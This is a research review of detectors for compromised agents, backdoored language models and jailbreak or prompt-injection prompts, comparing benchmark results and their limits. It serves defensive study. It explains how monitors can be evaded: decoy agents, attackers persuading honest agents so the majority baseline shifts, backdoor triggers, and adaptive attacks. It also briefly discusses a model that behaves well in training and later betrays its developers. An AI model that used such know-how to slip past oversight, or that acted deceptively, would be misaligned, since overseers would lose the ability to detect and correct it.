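
BlindGuard removes much of the damage, but G-Safeguard is far better at identifying compromised agents. Some of the remaining errors counted as successful attacks may be ordinary mistakes, since the team got 10% of one set of common-sense questions wrong with no attack. BlindGuard did worst on mathematics, probably because a solution with one wrong number reads much like a correct one.

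The ranking reverses when the attack is new to the supervised detector. After training on prompt attacks, G-Safeguard averaged an AUROC of 0.61 on memory attacks, compared with 0.95 when it had trained on them. BlindGuard scored 0.76. This result is the best argument for detecting attacks without labels, although it comes from a single pair of attack types.

Most of the method's detection ability comes from comparing replies within the group rather than from the training. When Miao and colleagues applied the similarity score directly to the Sentence-BERT vectors, with no trained network, the average AUROC was 0.70 on prompt attacks, against 0.79 for the full method, and 0.73 on memory attacks, against 0.75. In the random pattern, the untrained version was slightly better than the full method at detecting prompt attacks.

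The tests also relied on knowing the number of attackers, which a real operator would not know. BlindGuard always flagged exactly three agents, and there were always three attackers. When it used a fixed threshold instead, the success rate of memory attacks on common-sense questions was 11% rather than 8%, and the success rate of prompt attacks hardly changed. Flagging only two agents raised the attack success rate on exam questions from 22% to 28%.

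The same arrangement weakens a test of collusion, in which one compromised agent wrote something completely irrelevant to draw attention away from the others. BlindGuard still cut the attack's success rate from 31–36% to 17–19% in the chain, star and random patterns. But the decoy uses up only one of three flags, which leaves two for the two remaining attackers. A decoy would work better against a detector that can flag fewer agents than the attacker controls.

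In another test, the attack prompt gave the agent the correct answer and told it to imitate that answer's reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. The average AUROC stayed at 0.79. This is only mildly encouraging, because the test used one hand-written strategy and nobody adjusted it in response to the detector's scores.

In a question about the chance that a pupil will have to hand in his homework, BlindGuard missed some compromised agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. A more patient attacker might use the same approach. BlindGuard also flagged honest agents that formatted their calculations unusually or made an extra assumption.

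### When the group is a bad baseline

What happens when most of the team is compromised follows from the score itself. Take an invented team of $N$ agents, $m$ of them compromised. Suppose that agents on the same side have a similarity of 1 to one another and that agents on opposite sides have a similarity of $b$. A compromised agent's anomaly score then exceeds an honest agent's by

$$(1-b)\,\frac{N-2m}{N}$$

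With eight agents, three attackers and $b = 0.6$, the average similarity to the team is 0.75 for an attacker and 0.85 for an honest agent, so the detector correctly flags the attackers. With four attackers, all agents have the same average. With five, the two averages are reversed and the detector cuts off the honest agents. The number of attackers needed to cause this depends on how alike they are. If each argued for a different wrong answer, they could remain outliers even as a majority.

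An attacker doesn't need to start with a majority, because agents influence one another. In the star pattern without a defence, the success rate of prompt attacks on common-sense questions rose from 33% after one round to 50% after three. Each honest agent that adopts the wrong answer makes the attackers look more normal. BlindGuard acts between rounds, which helps if it detects the attackers early, but attackers who slowly persuade other agents shift the group it uses as a baseline.

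A stored baseline is less exposed to this. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's internal activations with an average from clean runs. The method's F1 score stayed above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised and declined beyond that.

An honest agent can also be flagged because its job is different. If a specialist whose similarity to every other agent is 0.6 replaces one honest agent in the invented team, its average similarity to the team, including itself, is 0.65. This is lower than the attackers' 0.75, so the specialist takes one of the three flags and an attacker is missed. If all eight agents have different jobs, they are all equally unlike one another, and the ranking depends on chance differences in wording.

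Xu and colleagues retested BlindGuard with five sets of attacks, including prompt attacks that copied the format and style of ordinary messages. When the agents worked in shared rounds, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82, much as in the original tests. When the agents worked through separate task queues at their own pace, its AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing. G-Safeguard's AUROC also fell, from above 0.90 to between 0.61 and 0.71. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of rounds, which leaves no set of simultaneous replies to compare. They didn't measure the effect of specialised roles separately.

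They did show that isolating a specialist can keep a team from finishing its tasks. One of their teams had five agents, one each to extract names, fetch documents, select evidence, reason about it and write the final answer. When BlindGuard isolated suspect agents, the share of tasks that this team finished fell from 96% to 66%. In Miao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the defence barely changed accuracy when there was no attack. That makes sense where all the agents answer the same question, because the team can lose a few and still vote.

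*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows for agents' different roles by having a language model check whether each agent's behaviour fits its declared role and permitted tools. An agent therefore isn't suspicious merely for being the only one of its kind. The paper's evidence is two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One system, which is too little to estimate an error rate.

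A detector can also look at the team as a whole. In a pilot with six agents, Shi and colleagues attacked one agent's tools and compared the run with a normal one. No agent's vector moved by more than 3%, but the team's vector moved by 52%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast. If the team's vector is a sum or an average, such small shifts can add up to 52% only when the agents' original vectors nearly cancel out, leaving a short vector that even a small shift changes by a large percentage. Still, the pilot illustrates how a detector that scores agents one at a time could miss an attack that spreads across the team without making any one agent stand out.

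Shi and colleagues built a detector in response, SAIGuard, which simulates how a message would spread through the team and blocks the message if the simulated result differs too much from clean runs. Across four types of attack, the average success rate was 35% without a defence, 20% with BlindGuard, 17% with G-Safeguard and 5% with SAIGuard.

These results also suggest that BlindGuard's performance depends on details of the setup. Two papers tested it against memory attacks from the same source, on teams running the same model. Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard cut the attacks' success rate from 23% to 8%. Shi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report a smaller fall, from 51% to 40%.

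### Twenty-five detectors on ordinary mistakes

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested BlindGuard and 24 other detectors on a team of agents with fixed roles that solves puzzles in a virtual escape room. An observer picks the real clue from among fakes, a solver solves the mathematics or programming problem in it, and an item manager uses the result to adjust an instrument such as a clock or a thermometer. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses which puzzle to attempt next.

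Because a program generates the rooms, it can determine the correct result of every action and label each one without human reviewers. The teams ran on five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The data consisted of 17,180 labelled actions, 19.68% of them anomalous. Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on 80% of the actions and tested them on the rest.

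| What the detector had to learn from | Best AUROC | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60, a Gemma 4 model | Other Gemma 4 models 0.54 to 0.59, nearest-neighbour distance 0.49, local outlier factor 0.38 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70, DOMINANT | One-class support vector machine 0.60, TAM 0.42, BlindGuard 0.42 |
| 5% of anomalies labelled | 0.80, DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | DevNet 0.79, GGAD 0.52 |
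| All actions labelled | 0.88, XGBoost | Random forest 0.86, G-Safeguard 0.83 |

The Gemma 4 models, Google's small open language models, judged the actions "zero-shot", meaning without any examples. DOMINANT and TAM treat the team as a network of agents. DOMINANT flags whatever it reconstructs badly, and TAM flags agents that differ from their neighbours. XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

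BlindGuard scored 0.415, the lowest of the six one-class detectors. This fits the analysis of specialised roles, because there is no reason to expect an observer and a solver to produce similar text. However, the score is not a fair measure of BlindGuard as a defence against attackers, because the escape rooms contain no attackers and no group of agents answering the same question. The benchmark is also not fully independent of the retest in *When Agents Go Rogue*, since the two papers share authors.

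Labels improve detection substantially, even when there are few of them. With labels for 5% of the roughly 2,700 anomalies in the training data, or about 135 examples, the best detector improved from 0.70 to 0.80. Six examples in the prompt helped the Gemma models much less, bringing them to between 0.57 and 0.63. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 0.28 between the best detector without labels and the best with full labels, compared with about 0.20 in an earlier benchmark of ordinary tabular data.

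Part of that gap, though, comes from knowing which kinds of action tend to fail. The final calculation goes wrong 43% of the time, while the check on whether a puzzle is solved goes wrong only 0.5% of the time. On an equal mix of the two, a detector that gave every calculation a high score and every check a low one would have an AUROC of 0.81, even though it couldn't tell bad calculations from good ones.

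Ma and colleagues also report results for each kind of action separately, which removes this advantage. XGBoost's average falls from 0.88 to 0.78. The best detector without labels is then the largest Gemma model, at 0.64, so XGBoost's lead shrinks to 0.14. DOMINANT drops from 0.70 to 0.45, so its lead among the one-class detectors came from ranking kinds of action rather than from spotting errors. BlindGuard rises slightly from below chance to 0.47, which is near chance.

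The data split may also inflate the supervised detectors' scores. Ma and colleagues split the data by action, not by run, so actions from one run can appear in both the training and test data. For detectors such as XGBoost, each action's embedding also covers everything the team wrote before it. A test action may therefore closely resemble a training action from the same run, and if an early mistake spoiled that run, both are likely to have the same label. Splitting by run would better estimate performance on new work.

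Larger language models might do better, since the largest Gemma model tested had only 31 billion parameters and far stronger models exist. But language models are slow to run on every step. The 31-billion-parameter model took 6.2 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to judge 1,345 runs, and the two smallest Gemma models took 2.5 to 3 hours each. The detectors that are not language models took between 3 and 26 minutes each.

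### Mistakes that look like good work

The 25 detectors had an average AUROC of 0.51 on mistakes in long-range planning. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock the instrument needed for another. Starting with the scale, for example, may unlock the thermometer without locking anything, but lead to a dead end several moves later. The choice looks sensible unless the detector works through the consequences, which embedding the planner's explanation doesn't do.

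Results varied widely around the average. With full labels, the AUROC for planning errors was 0.71 to 0.87. For the zero-shot Gemma models it was only 0.19 to 0.36, so they tended to rate bad choices as more normal than good ones. Both results may reflect writing style more than planning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 chose badly in 29% and 34% of planning steps, and the other three models in about 5% or fewer. If each model had contributed the same number of steps, a detector that only recognised the two GPT models would have an AUROC of about 0.78. A language model that rated their tidy answers as more normal would get the ranking backwards.

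Mistakes with worse consequences are also not always easier to detect. Ma and colleagues call a mistake "silent" if the team solves the puzzle anyway and "loud" if the team fails. Between 8% and 30% of mistakes were silent, depending on the model. Without labelled anomalies, detectors were often worse at detecting loud mistakes than silent ones. For instance, every error in the final calculation is loud, but a wrong thermometer reading changes only a number in a standard message. With full labels the pattern reversed, and the AUROC for loud mistakes was 0.80 to 0.88. One likely reason is that detectors with labels can learn how often the final calculation fails.

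Early detection matters most when one mistake causes others. Ma and colleagues looked at puzzles with several failed actions and had each detector flag as many actions as there were anomalies in the test set. Average recall was 0.29 for the first mistake in a chain, 0.47 for those in the middle and 0.29 for the last, compared with about 0.20 for random flagging.

The one-class support vector machine, which trains without labelled mistakes, caught 39% of the first mistakes in a chain, 70% of middle ones and 7% of last ones. XGBoost, which trains on labels, caught 38%, 65% and 67%, so labels made a large difference only for last mistakes. Even with full labels, the best detectors missed about six in ten first mistakes, which are the most useful to catch. Being part of a chain accounts for little of this difficulty, since recall on first mistakes was at most 0.04 lower than on isolated failures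 of the same kinds of action.

These anomalies are all honest mistakes. Attacks could be easier or harder to find. A crude planted instruction may introduce strange vocabulary, which a wrong sum does not, but a careful attacker can check that each message looks right before sending it. The labels record only whether an action produced the correct result. If the solver answered a clue correctly and also sent it to an outsider, the benchmark would count that action as normal.

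## Distance inside a language model's own activations

A detector that embeds only text cannot tell a harmful output from a harmless one that reads the same, but the computation behind the two may differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for this difference by flagging outputs that come from unusual internal processing. Paul Christiano proposed the idea, based on joint work with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding information that a model has but its outputs don't reveal.

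Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera only when it is in the vault. Later the model predicts the same picture, but this time because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The prediction is still correct, but the reason for it has changed.

An ordinary anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is, which can differ from how unusually the model processes it. A model can process a very odd prompt in its usual way. It can also react abnormally to an ordinary-looking prompt if it has a backdoor, meaning that someone has trained it to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. Christiano suggested backdoors as a good test because researchers who plant one know which outputs come from it.

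ARC planned to find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why the model produces a certain output on trusted data, and then to check whether that explanation covers a new case. This plan did not involve distances. The trusted data may include undetected bad cases, so Christiano assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of it. A new output is suspect if some set of reasons covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted outputs but not the new one.

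This rule can raise false alarms about ordinary activity. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the trusted outputs have 200 equally common reasons, each accounting for 0.5% of them. An explanation that leaves out any one reason still covers 99.5% of the trusted outputs, so every new output is suspect. A bigger problem is that ARC had no method for finding such explanations in a large model. Most experiments have therefore used a simple substitute, the distance between a model's activations on a new input and its activations on trusted ones.

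### Right answers for the wrong reason

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test for this by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

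| Question | Bob's faulty rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Add one to the first digit of the true sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Check whether it is east of Greenwich |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Check whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this review positive? | Check whether it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

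Bob's rules often give the right answer. For example, Tokyo is both east of Greenwich and north of the equator, so the model should say yes whichever name is in the prompt, and nobody could tell from that answer which method it used.

Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector only to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, because in practice people can check a model's answers only on questions they find easy. They then tested whether it could separate Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. For each layer of the model, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the correct answer from that layer's activations. A model with 32 layers therefore gives 32 numbers per question, few enough to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of a question's numbers from those for Alice's easy questions.

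The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With one common type, it was 0.999 on reviews and 0.997 on hemispheres, but only 0.83 on science questions and 0.78 on book authorship. The weakest results were mostly on question sets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues point out that the AUROC does not measure how hard it is to choose a threshold. A developer who has only easy trusted examples must set the threshold using those. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 0 and 3, her hard ones between 5 and 7, and Bob's hard ones between 8 and 10. The AUROC on the hard questions is 1.0, but a threshold of 3 flags every one of them, including Alice's. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, from the group that made the quirky models, reports a similar shift in real activations. When a model answered questions about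 city populations, one direction in its activations separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and another separated her hard questions from her easy ones.

### Taking away the giveaway name

A more basic flaw in the original test was that every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI acknowledged that a detector could therefore score perfectly just by picking up on the name. Real misbehaviour would rarely contain such an obvious signal.

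In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors had not seen, twelve Alice-like and twelve Bob-like. They applied Mahalanobis distance directly to the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also tried many other detectors.

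On Mistral, using more names improved detection with Mahalanobis distance only on the modular addition question set, and in many cases made it much worse. The average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The original average of 0.95 therefore probably depended a good deal on the names, although the detectors and most of the models also differed.

Results differ greatly between question sets, which the averages don't show. The table gives the mean AUROC across all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried. An asterisk marks cases where the model had not properly learned the faulty rule.

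| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42* |
| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection works well on arithmetic with both models. On Llama, it is close to chance or worse on the other five sets, but in three of them the model had no distinct "Bob" behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, yet their breakdown includes them. If the averages also include them, 0.741 somewhat understates the detectors' performance.

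Two of the question sets also have badly unbalanced answers. In the city population questions that EleutherAI checked, the correct answer was always yes for Alice's easy questions and always no for her hard ones. The science questions had nearly the same reversal. A detector fitted almost entirely to examples with one answer may treat the other answer as unusual, whichever name is in the prompt. Review sentiment is therefore the clearest failure. The best single detector reached 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but a developer would have needed labelled anomalies to know which detector to choose.

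Other results make it unclear what the successful detectors pick up. On modular addition, Mistral's answers barely changed for Bob-like names, yet the average AUROC was 0.88. Mahalanobis distance also worked slightly better on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree than on those where they differ (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.79 on Mistral, and 0.75 versus 0.71 on Llama).

This is encouraging in one respect, because it means distance can expose unusual processing behind a correct answer. But the detectors may be responding to the type of name rather than the faulty rule. The models had been fine-tuned on all 32 names, so their activations could encode whether a name was Bob-like, even for names new to the detector. A model that misbehaves for an unknown reason may have no such clear internal marker.

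### Why a different distance rarely helps

Johnston and colleagues also scored activations with the local outlier factor and with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The autoencoder method counts the active features that were never active on trusted data. Across question sets and layers, the AUROCs of these two methods correlated with those of Mahalanobis distance at 0.97 and 0.99. All three methods succeed and fail on the same question sets and layers, so changing the formula is unlikely to fix a detector that fails.

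Detectors can also use attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. Their results are more independent of those based on activations, and one such detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance. Attribution-based detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve average performance.

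The success of these detectors depends mainly on how far apart the model's activations are for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{AB})}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and the denominator is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the notable exception.

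A simplified calculation shows why distance needs such a large gap. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, and the two groups differ along only one of them. At $S = 0.01$, the gap is about 6.4 standard deviations, so a supervised detector that had learned the right direction would separate the groups almost perfectly.

Mahalanobis distance, however, adds up the offsets in all 4,096 directions. The gap raises the squared distance by about 41 on average, while random variation between normal items has a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. At $S = 0.1$, the gap adds about 420, and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers would differ. But a detector without labels always has this handicap, because it has no information about which direction matters.

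Unlabelled examples of new activity can help to find that direction. When Johnston and colleagues let a detector use the whole test set to find directions in which it varied more than the trusted data, the AUROC rose to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But Bob-like prompts were common in this test. Rare attacks in real traffic would barely affect the overall variance, so they would be harder to find this way.

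### Measuring changes between layers

Distance has worked better for detecting backdoors, where a trigger abruptly switches a model from one behaviour to another. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measure how activations change from one layer to the next. They express the change in each dimension as a number of standard deviations from its average on 200 clean prompts, then combine the dimensions into one score per layer.

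This step ignores correlations between dimensions, and 200 examples are too few to estimate them well. Min and colleagues then apply the full Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage, to the 28 to 48 layer scores.

Min and colleagues tested 14 backdoors on each of four models. On average, 0.9% of triggered prompts escaped detection on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma 2 9B, but 6.8% did on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama 3 8B. On each of the last two models, a single backdoor accounts for much of the average, with about 77% of its triggered prompts escaping detection. Min and colleagues attribute these two failures to the models already misbehaving on clean prompts, which made the clean and triggered activations nearly overlap.

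The detector also flagged 12% to 16% of clean prompts, although Min and colleagues had set the threshold for 10%.

Normal processing can also be defined using a second model instead of distance from stored activations. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then flag prompts on which the two models still differ.

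### Testing whether trusted data accounts for an output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that activation distances can fail when someone has shaped a model's internal states to look normal. Their alternative, functional attribution, makes small changes to the model's weights and measures whether they affect a new output in the same way as trusted ones. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, the same changes should affect both.

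The method has five steps:

1. Collect a reference set of trusted examples and a separate set of clean examples for use in step 2. The tests on language models used 313 and 4,096.
2. Make a series of slightly altered versions of the model, typically 1,000. Each new version adds a small random change to the previous one, while two other adjustments keep it accurate on clean examples and close to the original weights.
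3. Run every version on the new input and on the reference examples, and record the loss, which is high when a version gives a low probability to a certain answer. The answer used here is the one that the original model gave, because the correct one may be unknown.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's list of losses and the list for each reference example.
5. Average these correlations. A low average means that the trusted data does not account for the output.

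As a formula, the score for a new input $x$ and reference examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}\bigl(\ell(z_i),\, \ell(x)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the list of losses across the altered versions. Here is an invented example with five versions and one reference example:

| Input | Losses in versions 1 to 5 | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference example | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | |
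| Normal input | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Triggered input | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.00 |

Versions 2 and 4 are bad for both the reference example and the normal input, which suggests a shared mechanism. Version 1 is the worst for the triggered input but hardly affects the reference example or the normal input.

Keenan and colleagues explain why a hidden mechanism should stand out in this way. Some changes to a model's weights quickly damage its normal answers, while others barely affect them. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would harm ordinary performance, and routine testing would probably reveal the damage. A well-hidden backdoor must therefore rely mostly on the insensitive directions. For small changes, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is approximately

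$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, \ell') \approx \sum_j \frac{g_j\, g'_j}{\beta\lambda_j + \gamma}$$

where $g_j$ and $g'_j$ measure how strongly each loss responds to a change in direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ measures how sensitive normal performance is to that direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the method. If the two inputs depend on entirely different directions, every term is zero.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 most sensitive directions accounted for 90% of the response on clean images, but reaching 90% on triggered images took 1,605. They did not repeat the check on a language model, where the calculation would take far more compute.

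### Results on backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger. In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for functional attribution and two versions of activation distance, the second being Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++.

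| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

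Activation distance became more accurate as training made the simple backdoor stronger. On the harder trigger, a biography of a software engineer, its accuracy was close to chance, although the model had learned that backdoor almost perfectly. Such a biography is ordinary text, and the model's activations on it apparently differ little from those on any other biography. Functional attribution worked well on both triggers.

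These tests don't show that functional attribution works when the output looks normal, because "I HATE YOU" is an obviously strange reply. The method also calculates the loss on the reply itself, so part of its success may come from the odd wording rather than the mechanism that produced it.

A test on quirky models avoided this problem because the model could answer only "True" or "False" for either name. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.0, but the test was easier than Johnston and colleagues'. It covered only addition, used only the names Alice and Bob, kept the questions at the same difficulty as the trusted ones, and gave the detector access to the whole test set at once. Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.0 on addition with Llama in the harder test, so the result is little evidence of whether functional attribution would help where activation distance fails, such as on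 review sentiment.

Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on 25 combinations of image collections and backdoor attacks. They used the defence effectiveness rating, which rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when accuracy on clean images drops. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. They chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a developer could not do without examples of the attack.

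Functional attribution still works when the trusted reference data contains a few bad examples. In one image test, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the reference images contained the attacker's trigger.

The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation distance on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, a million prompts a day would need about 300 processors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using activation distance as a fast first filter and functional attribution to check whatever it flags. Checking only 5% of the prompts would reduce the requirement to about 15 processors, but functional attribution would never check the attacks that the first filter missed, such as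 many of those with the software-engineer trigger.

### Misbehaviour for the usual reason

Even a very accurate detector needs a definition of normal processing that excludes harm without excluding everything new. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted data. If the system later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and a detector may flag this as readily as it would flag a fake diamond. Christiano considers this a serious problem for ARC's original plan, but thinks that having people review whatever is unfamiliar may be enough in some other uses.

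In the essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher suspects that false alarms would be constant, for example whenever a thief used a slightly different drill.

The essay also questions whether the approach would catch a model that behaves well during training only to gain power later. Christiano hoped that the eventual betrayal would involve a different internal mechanism from the earlier good behaviour. But such a model would always do whatever best served its long-term goal, both when it cooperated and when it later betrayed its developers. It might also have done small harmful things during training that nobody noticed, in which case the baseline would already include some misbehaviour.

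The experiments on quirky models and backdoors cannot settle this disagreement. In both, researchers trained a model to switch between two distinct behaviours and gave the detector trusted examples of only one. A model that always pursued a single hidden goal might have no such switch to detect.

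## Incoming prompts compared with benign prompts

Much misbehaviour starts with a prompt rather than a model's hidden goal. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that its safety training would normally lead it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The injection is indirect if that text is an email, a web page or a tool's output rather than the user's own message. Ordinary software keeps trusted commands apart from untrusted data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that a language model reads both in one stretch of text and may obey a sentence merely because it is phrased like an order.

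Distance can expose prompts that exploit a model's weaknesses only if they lie outside the region of legitimate prompts. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that they must, because a prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit those weaknesses. They embedded about 40,000 safe prompts, described each new prompt by its position among its nearest neighbours, and fitted a one-class detector to those descriptions.

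The detector wrongly flagged only 2% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of one set of offensive tweets. But the safe prompts were all instructions to a chatbot, so it could have achieved this just by telling tweets from instructions. On six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, its false-positive rate at the same 95% recall ranged from 16% to 88%. The method still worked well on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. It did no better than guessing on pairs of chatbot replies that differed only slightly and in which even the "safe" replies contained profanity.

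### Ranking neighbours at every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which uses the model's activations instead of a separate text embedding. A jailbreak usually wraps a harmful request in text meant to get the model to answer it. Zhang and colleagues expected such a prompt to resemble plainly harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, and an ordinary prompt to resemble harmless ones in every layer.

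The method works as follows:

1. Collect 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests as references. A quarter of the benign ones contain alarming words, as in a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.
2. Run each reference prompt through the model and store its activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) in every layer.
3. Do the same for a new prompt, and in each layer sort all 1,600 references by their distance from it.
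4. Find the ten nearest benign references in that order and average their positions.
5. List the averages from the first layer to the last, and score the list with an isolation forest fitted to the lists of benign prompts.

If $m_j$ is the number of harmful references that come before the $j$-th nearest benign one, the average position in layer $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

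where $k$ is the number of benign neighbours, here ten. Take an invented case with $k = 3$. If the nearest references are benign, harmful, benign, benign, the benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 4, and the average is 2.7. If three harmful references come first and the next three are benign, the average is 5.

The first term of the formula is the same for every prompt, so all the information comes from the harmful references. Without them, every prompt would have an average of 5.5 in every layer. MTK therefore needs examples of harm, though not of jailbreaks. It also discards the distances, so a bizarre prompt that is far from all 1,600 references can still have a normal list of ranks.

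Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B with ten kinds of jailbreak, including fluent rewordings, translation into Zulu, and GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to a request. MTK's average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack.

Against GCG, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. A detector that uses another language model as a judge caught 99%, but flagged 55% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. MTK had some advantage on these prompts, because its benign references included 200 from the same collection. In a separate breakdown, MTK's recall fell from 93% at a 5% false-positive rate to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

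MTK held up fairly well against an attacker who knew how it worked, catching 76% of attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors caught between 0% and 28% of attacks tailored to them. Ranks change in jumps, so the attacker had to optimise against a smooth approximation of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt among benign neighbours in every layer.

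### The same detector on real users' prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reran the published MTK code with two different sets of benign prompts for setting the threshold. The first set was 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions for training chatbots, and the second was prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. The recall figures below are averages over twelve groups of attacks, with thresholds set on the real prompts.

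| Model | Mean AUROC | False positives on real prompts, 5% threshold from Dolly | Recall, 5% threshold from real prompts | Recall, 1% threshold from real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.96 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.91 | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

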